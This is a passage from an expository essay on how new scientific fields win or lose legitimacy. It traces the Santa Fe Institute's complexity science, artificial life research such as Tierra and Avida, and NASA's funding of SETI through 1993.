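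This supports Frickel and Gross's proposition that movements tend to start with high-status scholars, although it is less clear that these scholars were discontented. The physicist David Pines, another founder, insisted that "we weren't disillusioned" with universities. But Cowan complained that physicists had made a virtue of avoiding the "soft" sciences.

Prestige attracted people much faster than it raised money. Gell-Mann hoped for an endowment of $300 million. *The Santa Fe Institute's Economic and Geographical Influence on the Computational Bent* (Li Vigni, 2025) describes another early plan with a target of $230 million, including $80 million for forty professorships and $20 million for laboratories, offices and classrooms. The institute's whole budget for 1985 was $83,000.

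The first large grants came from the government. The Department of Energy promised $250,000 a year for four years. The head of the National Science Foundation was noncommittal until a dinner in 1986, when a former governor of New Mexico asked him what good his agency was. If experts only review proposals from experts in their own fields, the governor asked, "how can you possibly support anything new?" The foundation then matched the Department of Energy's grant. By 1995 the institute was still privately managed, but about half of its $5 million budget came from the federal government.

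The founders never raised enough money for a graduate school and gave up the idea after 1991. They relied on visitors instead. In 1995 only six researchers worked full time in Santa Fe, while 50 "external faculty" had jobs elsewhere. From 1988 the institute also ran summer schools, which more than a thousand students had attended by 2010. These arrangements were cheap and spread the institute's ideas, because visitors took them home. Ricard Solé, for example, has been an external professor since 1997 and founded a complex systems laboratory in Barcelona. But the institute depended on universities to employ most of its members and could not award doctorates to the students it attracted.

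Complexity scientists do nearly all their work on computers, and Li Vigni argues that money and geography are part of the reason. The institute's founders had planned some laboratories. In 1993, when the institute wanted to move into a mansion in the hills above Santa Fe, neighbours objected to the traffic and feared further building. The city allowed the move but banned laboratories. The institute's vice-president assured officials that its only experiments were "on whiteboards and computers". Li Vigni's point about money is convincing. The ban probably mattered less, because the institute had already existed for nine years without a laboratory, and the vice-president said it was not planning any.

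### The search for general laws

The institute's boldest claim was that very different complex systems follow the same laws. In a lecture in about 1993, John Holland, a computer scientist there, argued that economies, embryos, immune systems and computer networks only appear to be unrelated. He had an "intuition that there are general principles" governing all systems whose parts adapt to one another. Anyone who found these principles could use them on problems as different as AIDS and trade balances.

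The physicist Per Bak proposed a candidate for such a principle, which he called self-organised criticality. In his model, grains of sand drop onto a pile one at a time. Most grains cause a small slide or none, and a few cause large avalanches. The pile settles by itself into a state where avalanche sizes follow a power law, which means that each time the size doubles, the frequency falls by the same factor. Bak also saw this pattern in earthquakes, stock-market movements and extinctions, and concluded that "there must be a theory here". He expected such work to turn economics, psychology and evolutionary biology into hard sciences.

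This was a claim to jurisdiction over problems that other disciplines already studied, and some researchers in those disciplines resented it. After a workshop on the archaeology of the American Southwest, the archaeologist George Gumerman wrote to Gell-Mann that the organisers seemed to assume archaeologists could improve only by learning from the institute's experts. He asked whether his own ideas about complexity were "of any interest to the gurus". The institute printed his letter in its bulletin.

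### An approach to economics

The institute approached economists more carefully. John Reed, the head of the bank Citicorp, wanted to know why his economists had not foreseen heavy losses in Latin America. He agreed to pay for a two-week workshop in 1987, where ten economists met ten scientists chosen by the institute. Anderson led it with Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, so the economists had an eminent colleague in charge. Reed then committed $1 million over four years to a research programme under the economist Brian Arthur.

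Arthur was known for his work on increasing returns, which arise when a product becomes more attractive as more people use it. Economists had long found markets with increasing returns awkward because they have several possible outcomes. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) treats the outcome as the result of many small chance events.

In a version of the model with made-up numbers, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. The variables n_A and n_B count the buyers who have already chosen each technology.

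| Type of buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + n_A | 7 + n_B |
| Prefers B | 7 + n_A | 10 + n_B |

At first, all buyers choose their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Suppose A gets four ahead. A buyer who prefers B now gets more from A, because the four extra users outweigh the preference, which is worth only three. From then on, everyone chooses A. B could have won just as easily. With these numbers, one side gets four ahead after 16 buyers on average. If each new user made a technology less attractive instead, buyers would move away from the leader, and each technology would end up with about half the market.

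The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to a buyer plus 1 for each earlier user, while B is worth 7 plus 2 for each earlier user. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. A is worth 110 to the 101st buyer, but B would have been worth 207 if the earlier buyers had all chosen it. No single buyer can gain by switching, because B has no users and is still worth only 7. Arthur called this lock-in, and gave the QWERTY keyboard as an example. Its inventor arranged the keys to stop early typewriters from jamming, and typists then learned that layout.

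Popular accounts described Arthur as an outcast whom economists refused to hear. *Increasing Returns*, a Santa Fe Institute page about his work, reports that four leading journals rejected his paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* printed it. Krugman, in *The Legend of Arthur*, called the story of an obstinate profession "pure fiction". He counted about 140 papers on increasing returns in mainstream journals by 1987, and thought Arthur's models were much like those Thomas Schelling had developed in the 1970s. Krugman had helped bring increasing returns into trade theory, so he had a personal interest in who received credit. But Arthur's 1983 paper supports his claim that economists were already studying the subject. In a footnote, Arthur described a "vigorous literature" on economies with increasing returns and cited Krugman among others.

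Journals can reject a good paper on a subject they often publish, so both men may be right about the facts. Arthur's contribution was to explain clearly how chance events determine which of several possible outcomes occurs. Sceptical economists replied that such outcomes do real harm only if people know of a better alternative and could switch to it cheaply, which is harder to demonstrate than the mathematical result.

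Economists did take up the idea. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of the version Arthur published in 1989 and notes that economics and business courses teach it. Page is affiliated with the institute, but citations are easy to check. They are weaker evidence that economists accepted complexity science, because Arthur had written the model before the institute existed and economists could use it without believing that economies and immune systems obey common laws. This looks like selective absorption, since economists adopted the result without the larger claim.

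### John Horgan's criticism

By the mid-1990s the institute had appeared in several popular books. Then the journalist John Horgan asked how much the institute had discovered, in a *Scientific American* article titled *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995). He began with the word "complexity", for which the physicist Seth Lloyd had listed at least 31 definitions.

One definition measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Random letters have no pattern that a program could use to shorten them, so by this definition a text typed by monkeys is more complex than *Finnegans Wake*. Another popular idea placed complexity at "the edge of chaos", a narrow region between rigid order and randomness. Christopher Langton, who organised a 1987 workshop on artificial life, and Norman Packard had concluded from computer experiments that systems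 process information best there. Two other researchers at the institute, Melanie Mitchell and James Crutchfield, did not find this in their own experiments. Mitchell complained that supporters of the idea kept changing the definition in response.

A field can survive having many definitions. Computer scientists did well with at least four, and biologists still disagree about what life is. But multiple definitions are a more serious problem for someone who claims to have general laws of complex systems, because nobody can test such a law without knowing which systems it covers.

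Horgan's other main charge was that researchers mistook resemblance for explanation. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist on the institute's board, said that too many of them assumed a simulation was a decent model because it was "reminiscent" of something in nature. Bak's theory was open to the same objection. Sidney Nagel and colleagues in Chicago had found that their real sandpile didn't follow a power law, but alternated between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches. Bak replied that other experiments supported his theory. But even if the pile had followed a power law, that would not have shown that sandpiles and stock markets share a cause. Horgan pointed out that human intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies both fit a bell curve, yet nobody looks for a common cause.

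Anderson had doubts too, and told Horgan that he did not believe in a single theory of all complex systems. His famous 1972 essay, *More Is Different*, had argued that each level of nature needs its own laws and that psychology is not just applied biology. Complexity scientists liked to cite the essay against physicists who thought everything followed from the laws of particles, but its argument also counts against a single theory of complexity.

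Horgan went too far in one place, where he wrote that the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues had "refuted" the idea that simple rules in a computer can reveal the rules behind complicated things in nature. They had argued that nobody can prove a numerical model of a natural system true, because our knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That is also true of weather models, yet forecasters learn a lot by checking them against what happens.

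### How the institute responded

Arthur told Horgan that journalists were responsible for 90 percent of the exaggeration. Holland's lecture suggests otherwise, since Holland himself made one of the grandest claims, and he was considered one of the more modest researchers, according to Horgan.

The institute's leaders took the criticism more seriously. According to Li Vigni, they removed some people and officially abandoned the search for a general theory. Researchers turned to narrower theories that still crossed disciplines, on subjects such as contagion, ageing and the growth of cities. In 1996 the institute advertised for postdoctoral researchers and promised special consideration to anyone who planned to do experiments or collect data elsewhere. The article probably hastened a change that had already begun, since Mitchell had told Horgan that she didn't even know what a unified theory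 would mean.

### A discipline that never formed

Li Vigni concludes that the founders failed to create a discipline. In his account, they tried to make complexity science legitimate with eminent names, favourable press coverage, private donors and summer schools. These brought attention and students but not the means to train and employ a new generation. There are still few doctoral programmes, textbooks or university courses in complexity science. Only six of the 115 complexity scientists he interviewed still supported the idea of a separate discipline, and five of those six were entrepreneurs who raised money and built institutions for the field.

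Li Vigni proposes the term "scientific platform" for an arrangement in which researchers from several disciplines meet, share tools and apply for money together under the name of complexity, but keep their careers in their own disciplines. The name can help them win funding. The European Commission spent more than €100 million on complex systems projects between 2004 and 2015, and one of its officials told Li Vigni that some applicants only pretended to use the field's ideas. But the name can also be a burden among colleagues, and a German biophysicist described a research team that left "complexity" out of a project's title because the word was "too oversold".

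The number of complexity institutes rose from about ten in 1994 to sixty in 2010, then levelled off, and some have closed. A young researcher can spend a few years at one and then struggle to find a permanent job, because a physics department may think research on society contains too little physics.

This is good evidence that complexity science did not become a discipline, but the founders' ideas could still have spread. The best case for that is network science, which studies the pattern of links in systems such as the internet, friendships and food webs. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, who wrote one of its founding papers in 1998, both had ties to the institute. Li Vigni thinks the success of network theory probably explains the boom in complexity institutes after 2000. He also notes that some network specialists now hold central positions in physics and computer science, which counts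 as absorption by the standards used here.

Network scientists also revived the hope of a general law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert argued that many large networks are "scale-free", meaning the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^−α. If α is 3, nodes with 20 links are one-eighth as common as nodes with 10. Such networks have a few hubs with far more links than most nodes. For years many researchers assumed that most real networks were scale-free.

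In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2019), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the assumption. For each of nearly 1,000 biological, technological, social and other networks, they checked whether a power law was a plausible fit and whether other curves fitted better. Only 4 percent met their strictest criteria. For most networks, a log-normal distribution, which also allows for a few very large hubs, fitted at least as well. Barabási replied that nobody should expect a pure power law in real networks, because many other processes also affect how links form. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues then used a looser definition, based only on the largest hubs, and found that scale-free networks are not so rare.

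The looser definition is reasonable, but it makes the law less informative because networks that differ in most other ways can satisfy it. The exchange still went better than the one about the edge of chaos. Each side stated a definition that others could apply to public data, and Clauset, a former fellow at the Santa Fe Institute, was testing one of his own field's favourite claims.

Agent-based models, in which a computer simulates many individuals who follow simple rules, are less clearly the institute's achievement. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) traces social simulation back to a doctoral thesis written about five years after the first programmable computer began operating. The institute did help to popularise these models. Langton's free program Swarm was one of two simulation tools used in fields from theoretical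 biology to military planning.

Whether a discipline accepted such methods depended partly on how useful they were to it. Physicists who simulated epidemics found public health officials reluctant at first to treat them as colleagues, but some won the officials over by making successful predictions and spending time with them. Many geographers, by contrast, still regard computer models of cities as reductionist.

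The 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, awarded for work on "complex physical systems", shows that physicists value the study of complex systems, but not that they accept complexity science as a field of its own. Syukuro Manabe and Klaus Hasselmann shared half the prize for modelling the Earth's climate, and Giorgio Parisi received the other half for finding hidden patterns in disordered materials. They did much of this work as physicists and climate scientists before the Santa Fe Institute was founded in 1984. Physicists had used the word "complexity" in this sense since the 1970s, and researchers in that tradition often ignore the institute or even look down on it.

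### The institute in 2026

The Santa Fe Institute is still small and private. Its budget was about $12 million a year in 2019–20, far below what the founders had hoped for. By 2026 it also had an office for applied complexity with its own fellows and projects. In April 2024 its two boards met to discuss the field's past and future at a symposium called *Second Foundation* (Santa Fe Institute, 2024). Its press has published a collection of the field's foundational papers, more than 2,000 pages long, with introductions by current researchers. Choosing those papers is a form of boundary work, since it gives a loosely connected field an agreed set of predecessors.

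In *Living in Complexity* (Feliciangeli, 2026), a master's thesis on the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, researchers describe the hub as a welcome alternative to traditional disciplines but struggle to feel that they belong in complexity science or have a secure future in it. Younger researchers still have this problem, which the founders' graduate school might have eased.

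## Artificial life and the problem of testing its claims

Researchers in artificial life study living systems by trying to build them, mostly as software but also as robots or as chemical systems in test tubes. In September 1987 Christopher Langton, one of the researchers behind the "edge of chaos" idea, held a workshop on such systems at Los Alamos, sponsored by the Santa Fe Institute and Apple Computer, among others. About 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists, anthropologists and others spent five days on one another's models. Dorin and Stepney (2024), in *What Is Artificial Life Today, and Where Should It Go?*, date most of this work to between the 1950s and the 1980s, but say that the field came together only after the workshop.

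### Life as it could be

In *Artificial Life*, the field's founding paper, Langton complained that biologists have only one example of life to study. All known organisms share a carbon chemistry and a common descent, so nobody can tell which of their features are essential to life and which are accidents of Earth's history. Biologists are unlikely to find extraterrestrial life soon, so Langton proposed creating other examples. Chemists had learned a great deal by making compounds that do not occur in nature, and he expected biologists to learn as much from "life-as-it-could-be".

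Artificial life had one impressive precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to reproduce. He imagined a machine floating on a pond full of spare parts, able to build any machine from a description. Given a description of itself, it would build a copy, but the copy would have no description and so could not reproduce. The machine therefore has to use the description twice, once as instructions for building the copy and once as data to duplicate and pass on to it. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in these same two ways.

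Von Neumann reached a conclusion about reproduction in general that biologists could check in real cells. Many later models produced no conclusion as definite. Suppose a programmer writes a simulation in which creatures evolve two sexes. Running it proves that the simulation's rules can produce two sexes. If a biologist objects that real animals did not evolve sexes that way, the programmer can answer that the model is about life as it could be. But then agreement with real animals would not support the model either, and it is unclear what observation could show it wrong.

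Langton's plan was also circular. Artificial organisms can serve as extra examples of life only if they are alive, and to decide whether they are, researchers need the general account of life they hoped to get from the examples. According to Horgan, Langton was willing to call simulated creatures alive if they organised themselves, ate, reproduced and evolved. A biologist who disagreed with Langton could not settle the matter by examining the program, because the two might agree completely about what it does.

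### Tierra and its parasites

Thomas Ray, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Delaware, wrote the best-known of the early programs, Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), he said he wanted "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He counted a system as alive if it copies itself and can keep evolving in ways its maker did not plan. In most simulations of evolution, the programmer decides in advance what counts as success, and the simulator does the copying. Each creature in Tierra is a short program that copies itself, and it succeeds by leaving more copies.

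Ordinary machine code does not suit this purpose, because almost any random change stops a program from working. Self-copying code that evolved might also spread to other machines, which was especially worrying soon after a worm disrupted computer networks in November 1988. Ray therefore wrote software that imitates a separate computer, and his creatures are only data outside it. Its language has 32 instructions, one for each possible pattern of five binary digits, so changing a digit always produces another valid instruction. Programs also find pieces of code by pattern instead of by address. If the pattern 0001 follows a jump instruction, the system looks for the nearest 1110 and continues from there.

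Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor, in a "soup" of memory with room for 60,000 instructions, or 750 ancestors. The ancestor reproduces in three steps:

1. It measures its own length.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length, where other creatures cannot write.
3. It copies itself into the block, and the copy starts to run as a separate creature.

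According to Hayles's *Narratives of Artificial Life*, Ray programmed the system to change a random digit once in every 10,000 instructions executed and to make a copying error once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. At that copying error rate, between 3 and 8 percent of the ancestor's copies would contain a copying error. A "slicer" gave each creature a turn on the processor. Ray told the University of Delaware's *Messenger* that the creatures would live forever without the "reaper", which made room by deleting the oldest creatures and those that made the most errors.

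Ray left the program running overnight and hoped at best for a creature that differed from the ancestor by an instruction or two. In the morning he found many new kinds. Some were only 45 instructions long and had no copying code. Creatures could not write in one another's memory, but they could run one another's code. When a short creature searched for the pattern that marked the copying section, it found a match in a neighbour and used that section to copy itself. Ray called these parasites. Later runs produced "hyperparasites". When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying code, the code did not return control to the parasite, so the parasite's processor time went into making more hyperparasites.

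In Tierra, something like parasitism arose from copying, mutation and competition for memory, even though nobody had programmed it in. Anyone can test this by removing the hosts, because the parasites cannot copy themselves without them. But Tierra is much weaker evidence about how real parasites evolved, because no measurement of tapeworms or cuckoos would have counted against what happened in the program.

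Hayles, a literary scholar, noticed how much of Tierra's appeal came from the way people described it. Tierra's output is a set of bar graphs showing how many programs of each length exist at a given time. Researchers study the code to work out what the programs are doing, then describe it with words such as "ancestor" and "parasite". A promotional video by the Santa Fe Institute showed the programs as stylised ants. Hayles argued that people come to see self-copying programs as living organisms largely through such stories. This seems right about the claim that the programs are alive, but "parasite" also describes a dependence that anyone can test.

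The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich, who did fieldwork at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related criticism in his 1998 book *Silicon Second Nature*. He argued that researchers there built their own culture's ideas about kinship, competition and creation into their simulated worlds. If he is right, a simulation that turns out as its author expected is poor evidence that nature works the same way.

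### A forecast of new organisms

Some of the field's members expected artificial organisms as well as better models. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, who worked at a law firm, wrote an essay that, like Langton's paper, was titled *Artificial Life* (1990). They predicted that organisms designed by people would probably emerge "within fifty to a hundred years" and then reproduce and evolve. They thought this evolution would be very fast, because the organisms could eventually redesign their own equivalent of genes and pass the improvements on directly.

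Farmer and Belin called the arrival of artificial life probably the most significant event since human beings appeared. They thought artificial life could become humanity's most beautiful creation or "the ugliest terrestrial disaster". They were most frightened of self-reproducing weapons, which people might be unable to dismantle even if every government agreed to. They wanted treaties to prevent anyone from building such weapons, and they thought people should start to shape artificial life before it arrived.

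They gave reasons for their timetable, so it is easier to judge than most predictions. They estimated that the human brain has 10 billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of about a trillion bits per second. Computers were becoming about 1,000 times more powerful every twenty years, so they predicted that machines would match the brain by about 2025. Even if their estimate of the brain's power was wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only twenty years. Software was harder to predict because small random changes break ordinary programs. They still expected artificial life to emerge fully by the middle of the twenty-first century.

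So far they seem to have been right that software would be the harder part. Single graphics chips passed a trillion operations per second well before 2025. But Stepney (2025), in *Towards Origins of Virtual Artificial Life*, compared existing systems with a list of requirements for life and found none that meets them all, though some are arguably "partially alive". The forecast's deadline is 2040 at the earliest.

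Farmer and Belin admitted being deliberately provocative. Their essay did not help biologists decide whether a particular model was correct, and it may have made the field sound less like biology. Holme and Tsvetkova think the early excitement was much like today's arguments about conscious chatbots and superhuman AI, and that predictions in artificial life have since become somewhat more modest.

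### "Fact-free science"

The best-known criticism came from John Maynard Smith, who had pioneered the use of mathematics in evolutionary biology. He took an early interest in the Santa Fe Institute's work and twice spent a week there. He then told Horgan that artificial life was "basically a fact-free science". He said that on his last visit only he had mentioned a fact, and that people had considered this "in rather bad taste".

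Maynard Smith had made his name with abstract models. His models of animal contests left out nearly everything about the animals, but they were about behaviour that field biologists could observe. Stuart Kauffman, a former student of his and one of the most ambitious researchers in artificial life, partly agreed with him, saying that the field sometimes drifted so far that he could not tell claims about the world from "really neat computer games". Langton seemed less worried and suggested that science might become more "poetic".

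One defence is that simulations are thought experiments, which nobody expects to contain new facts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the field's models as thought experiments with a computer as a prosthetic. Another philosopher, Mark Bedau, makes a similar case in Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues (2002), *The View From Elsewhere*. He writes that theories in words often sound plausible until someone tries to make them precise enough to program, and that people are bad at predicting how complicated systems will behave. A simulation can therefore show what a theory implies.

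Michael Wheeler, also a philosopher, disagrees in the same article. He argues that a computer program is not a thought experiment, because thought experiments take place in the imagination. If exploring a merely possible world were enough, many ordinary mathematical models in biology would also be thought experiments. He sees simulations as closely related to those models, with the advantage that they can drop unrealistic assumptions that mathematicians make for convenience, such as infinite populations or random mating.

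This dispute affects what evidence researchers must provide. A thought experiment can refute the claim that something is impossible, as Tierra refutes the claim that parasitism has to be designed. Maynard Smith's complaint does not apply to such results. But a researcher who says a simulation explains how real animals evolved is making the kind of claim that biologists make with mathematical models, and needs the same evidence. Wheeler's view would give artificial life a clearer place in biology but leave its researchers less free to ignore the facts.

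### What the neighbours thought

The article grew out of a workshop in Prague in September 2001, where eight researchers discussed how other disciplines saw artificial life. Most worked in or close to the field, so the article gives the views of well-informed insiders rather than survey results.

Linguists had hardly noticed artificial life. Jason Noble looked through recent introductory linguistics courses and textbooks and found no trace of it. Artificial life researchers had shown that simulated speakers and hearers can evolve shared signals for their meanings, but linguists took such signals for granted and wanted to know about grammar. Noble also blamed modellers who knew too little about language, though he made an exception for a group of linguists and computer scientists in Edinburgh. One member, Simon Kirby, thought linguists might need simulations to study how learning, culture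 and biological evolution affect one another.

Biologists had noticed artificial life, but some disliked it. Philip Husbands recalled that they saw its researchers as "meddlers" who arrived with laptops to solve the fundamental problems of biology before moving on. Many field biologists dislike theorists' mathematics, and Seth Bullock hoped that simulations could help the two groups understand each other. But he admitted that modellers had no standard way to describe a simulation on paper, and that audiences tended to see more realism in a simulation than its author had put in. Anil Seth noted that ecologists had debated models of individual animals for more than a decade. One reviewer of that work warned that a model with enough adjustable settings will produce whatever result its author wants.

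Philosophers had mixed views. Kim Sterelny thought defining life was a "quaintly old-fashioned project" and doubted that simulations would reveal much about life in general. Bedau replied that the interesting question is why the typical features of life, such as complex, adaptive organisation, occur together in nature. This is a better question than how to define "life". Bedau conceded, however, that nobody yet knew whether a single explanation exists.

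The participants also argued about what kind of field they wanted. Husbands described the Ratio Club, a London dining club whose members, including Alan Turing, discussed brains and machines from 1949 to 1953. They took one another's ideas back to their own disciplines, and hardly any wanted to found a new one. Ezequiel Di Paolo thought artificial life might do best as a similar "flag of convenience", under which people develop methods for others to use. Some participants went further and said the older disciplines should absorb the field once researchers had refined their techniques. Others thought it should survive because it kept producing new tools.

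### An experiment with a control

In May 2003 *Nature* published an experiment that avoided most of these complaints. Richard Lenski, who ran it with three colleagues, was already well known for his long-running work on evolving bacteria. They used Avida, a descendant of Tierra, to study the old problem of how complex features evolve. A feature such as the eye needs many parts to work together, and critics of evolution had long asked how random mutations could assemble one.

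Avida's organisms, like Tierra's, are programs that copy themselves. They are written in a language of 26 instructions. The team started 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical organisms that could reproduce but could not do any logic. An organism received extra processor time if it performed any of nine logic functions on numbers from its environment, with larger rewards for harder functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two binary numbers and marks the positions where their digits match. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU took 19 instructions.

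Organisms in 23 of the 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which they rewarded only EQU, and none of those evolved it. Evolution could build the complex function, but only when simpler functions were also rewarded. No particular simpler function was essential, and some initially harmful mutations became steps toward EQU. The team could establish this because the computer had saved every ancestor, and they could disable a program's instructions one at a time to see which ones EQU needed.

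Unlike most earlier work in the field, this experiment could easily have proved its authors wrong. If EQU had evolved just as often without rewards for simpler functions, they would have been wrong about stepping stones. They also did not need to claim that their programs were alive. Lenski was studying the same general questions in living cells. *BIOCOMPLEXITY* (Lenski, 2003), an annual report on a federal grant, describes a project that combined "bacterial and computational experiments".

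The design might have disappointed Ray, who had dismissed simulations with preset measures of success as "dead ended, not alive". The Avida team decided in advance which functions to reward, which gave evolution less freedom but made a control possible. Because the team chose the rewards, the experiment could show that evolution can produce a complex function through useful intermediate steps, but not whether the eye had such steps. Only biologists who study real animals can find that out. Publication in *Nature* and money from a federal biology programme are good signs of acceptance, but Lenski's reputation probably helped, and programmers without a biologist might not have been taken as seriously.

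### Its own journal, and other people's tools

Artificial life has the institutions of a small separate field. Langton was the founding editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, which began publishing in the winter of 1993–94 and reached its 30th volume in 2024. An international society runs a conference, and European researchers had their own conference series from the early 1990s. However, Di Paolo wrote in the 2002 article that the overwhelming majority of the field's researchers had a background or post in computer science, so most of them depended for jobs on a discipline that does not study life.

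In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2022) says that artificial life has influenced cognitive science considerably but still has had no explicit impact on biology. He suggests that biologists prefer to study living things directly, and that living things are more complex than the models. But computational models are now common in biology, so he thinks one could say that biologists and others have absorbed the field's methods.

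Many biologists now use simulations, but they did not all get them from artificial life. Ecologists were debating their own models of individual animals while Langton's field was still young. Avida is a much better example of the field's influence, because it developed directly from Tierra. Gershenson also mentions "xenobots", small bodies that researchers designed with artificial evolution and built from frog embryo cells. These designs can plainly fail, since the cells may not move as the simulation predicted.

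Harvey (2024) makes a larger claim for the field's influence, that an approach inspired by cybernetics or artificial life made deep learning possible, and with it the recent advances in AI. The claim is easier to defend for cybernetics than for artificial life. Researchers proposed networks of artificial neurons in the 1940s, more than forty years before Langton's workshop, so artificial life can at most share the credit.

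Researchers in artificial life were slow to take up large language models. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois et al., 2024) counted only one paper on them at the previous year's conference. Among the uses it describes is simulated evolution, where a language model trained on programmers' edits can replace random mutations with sensible changes. Researchers have used this to explore robot designs much faster. Language models can also judge which results are interesting, a quality nobody knows how to define in code. These uses may speed up the search for lifelike behaviour, but they do not show biologists whether the behaviour has anything to do with life.

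Selective absorption describes biology's response to artificial life better than marginalisation does, though biology has absorbed less of the field than its supporters suggest. Biologists took up digital evolution for experiments they could not run on animals, but they did not adopt the name "artificial life" or Langton's aim of a general theory of life. That aim is still marginal among biologists, but it has not disappeared. Stepney's 2025 review of how close programs have come to being alive appeared in a Royal Society biology journal.

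## How the search for alien intelligence lost public money and astrobiology won it

Unlike artificial life researchers, who can build the things they study, researchers who look for life beyond Earth have never had a specimen. This has been a problem for two related fields. In SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, astronomers look for radio signals and other signs of technology. Exobiologists, who now usually call themselves astrobiologists, study how life begins and where else it might exist, including life as simple as microbes. NASA, the US space agency, paid for both kinds of research in the 1980s. By 2000 it had a national institute for astrobiology and apparently paid for no SETI searches.

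### A science without a specimen

In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson called exobiology a curious development, a "science" that "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" (quoted in Today in Science History). He thought humans were such a quirky product of evolution on Earth that nobody should expect to find anything like them elsewhere. *Paleontological Tests* (Lineweaver, 2007) reports that he also argued that biologists could judge this question better than physicists. He was claiming the question for his own discipline as well as doubting that exobiology was a science.

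The geneticist Joshua Lederberg answered Simpson in a review of his later book *Biology and Man*. Lederberg agreed that nobody had conclusive evidence of life elsewhere, but said this was why biologists wanted to look, because an answer either way would improve their understanding of evolution. He also thought Simpson was rash to call the chances of usefully communicating with intelligent aliens "effectively nil" when there was no evidence on either side.

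Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand made a broader reply in 2005, which Wright (2018) quotes at length in *SETI is Part of Astrobiology*. They pointed out that astrophysicists had spent decades looking for black holes before they had compelling evidence, and that physicists were still looking for the Higgs boson (detected in 2012). These examples answer Simpson well because they show that a science can begin before anyone has found its subject. But SETI researchers had much less to guide them than physicists, who had a theory that predicted how a Higgs boson would behave and so could have learned a lot from not finding one.

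### Project Ozma and Senator Proxmire

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching for alien signals at microwave radio frequencies, which travel well between the stars. The next year the astronomer Frank Drake observed two nearby stars with a radio telescope in West Virginia. His search, Project Ozma, picked up one promising signal, which turned out to come from a secret military radar.

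For a small meeting in 1961, Drake wrote an equation for N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we might detect:

N = R* · fp · ne · fl · fi · fc · L

R* is the rate at which suitable stars form, fp is the fraction of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each system with planets. fl is the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of those on which it becomes intelligent, and fc is the fraction of those on which intelligent life develops the means to communicate. L is the number of years a civilisation sends detectable signals. Critics pointed out that scientists had hard data on only one of the seven terms. The people at the meeting concluded that N might be below a thousand or as high as a billion.

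NASA became involved through John Billingham, a doctor at its Ames Research Center in California, who tells the story in a chapter of NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015). In 1971 he helped to organise a design study called Project Cyclops. Its engineers described an array of up to 1,000 radio dishes, each 100 metres wide, that would cost $6 billion to $10 billion in total. They intended NASA to build it in stages and search after each one. But Billingham had asked for an artist's picture of the full array, and many people who saw it assumed that SETI required the whole sum.

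Most scientists still considered the subject a novelty, so Billingham held workshops in 1975 and 1976 with prominent researchers, including Lederberg. At one of them, participants changed the field's name from "communication with extraterrestrial intelligence" to "search for extraterrestrial intelligence", because "communication" suggested a two-way exchange.

NASA then asked Congress for $2 million to start a seven-year search. In 1978 Senator William Proxmire gave the project a "Golden Fleece", his award for wasting taxpayers' money, and Congress removed the funding. That October the White House science adviser, Frank Press (1978), wrote to one of SETI's supporters that the administration would try again, "perhaps in another guise".

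NASA kept the work going quietly within its exobiology programme. Proxmire noticed, and in July 1981 he asked the Senate to ban it. In his speech, reprinted in Cosmic Search's *Letters* (1982), he said a full search would cost at least $50.9 million over ten years, when Congress was trying to cut spending. He cited the physicist Frank Tipler's argument that any civilisation able to send signals would also have developed interstellar travel and would already be here. He added that a message might take a million years to arrive, by which time its senders could be extinct.

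Proxmire's last reason depended on his mistaken belief that any intelligent life would have to be outside our galaxy. The Cyclops engineers had planned to search stars within 1,000 light years, whose signals would be at most 1,000 years old. Tipler's argument was more serious, but he assumed that civilisations would find travel worthwhile. Drake and Bernard Oliver, the engineer who had led the Cyclops study, replied that radio is far cheaper. Nobody made these points in the Senate that day. Senator Jake Garn joked about the difficulty of finding intelligence in Washington and accepted the amendment.

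The astronomer Carl Sagan then met Proxmire and persuaded him that the project had scientific merit. In 1982 Sagan published a petition in *Science*, signed by 70 scientists, including seven Nobel laureates. They wrote that no theoretical argument about aliens should be "a substitute for an observational program". Proxmire stopped opposing SETI, and Congress restored its funding for 1983.

| Fiscal year | NASA funding for SETI | Event |
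|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $140,000 | First design studies |
| 1979 | $300,000 | Congress refuses $2 million for a search |
| 1981 | $1.9 million | Proxmire attacks the programme again |
| 1982 | None | His amendment takes effect |
| 1983 | $1.8 million | Congress restores the programme |
| 1990 | $4.2 million | NASA builds its search equipment |
| 1992 | $12.25 million | The programme reaches its largest budget |
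| 1993 | $12 million | The search begins |

### Eleven months of searching

NASA began its search on 12 October 1992, 500 years after Columbus reached America. Astronomers at Ames used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to examine selected stars, while a second team in California began to survey the whole sky with less sensitivity. NASA planned to spend about $100 million over ten years.

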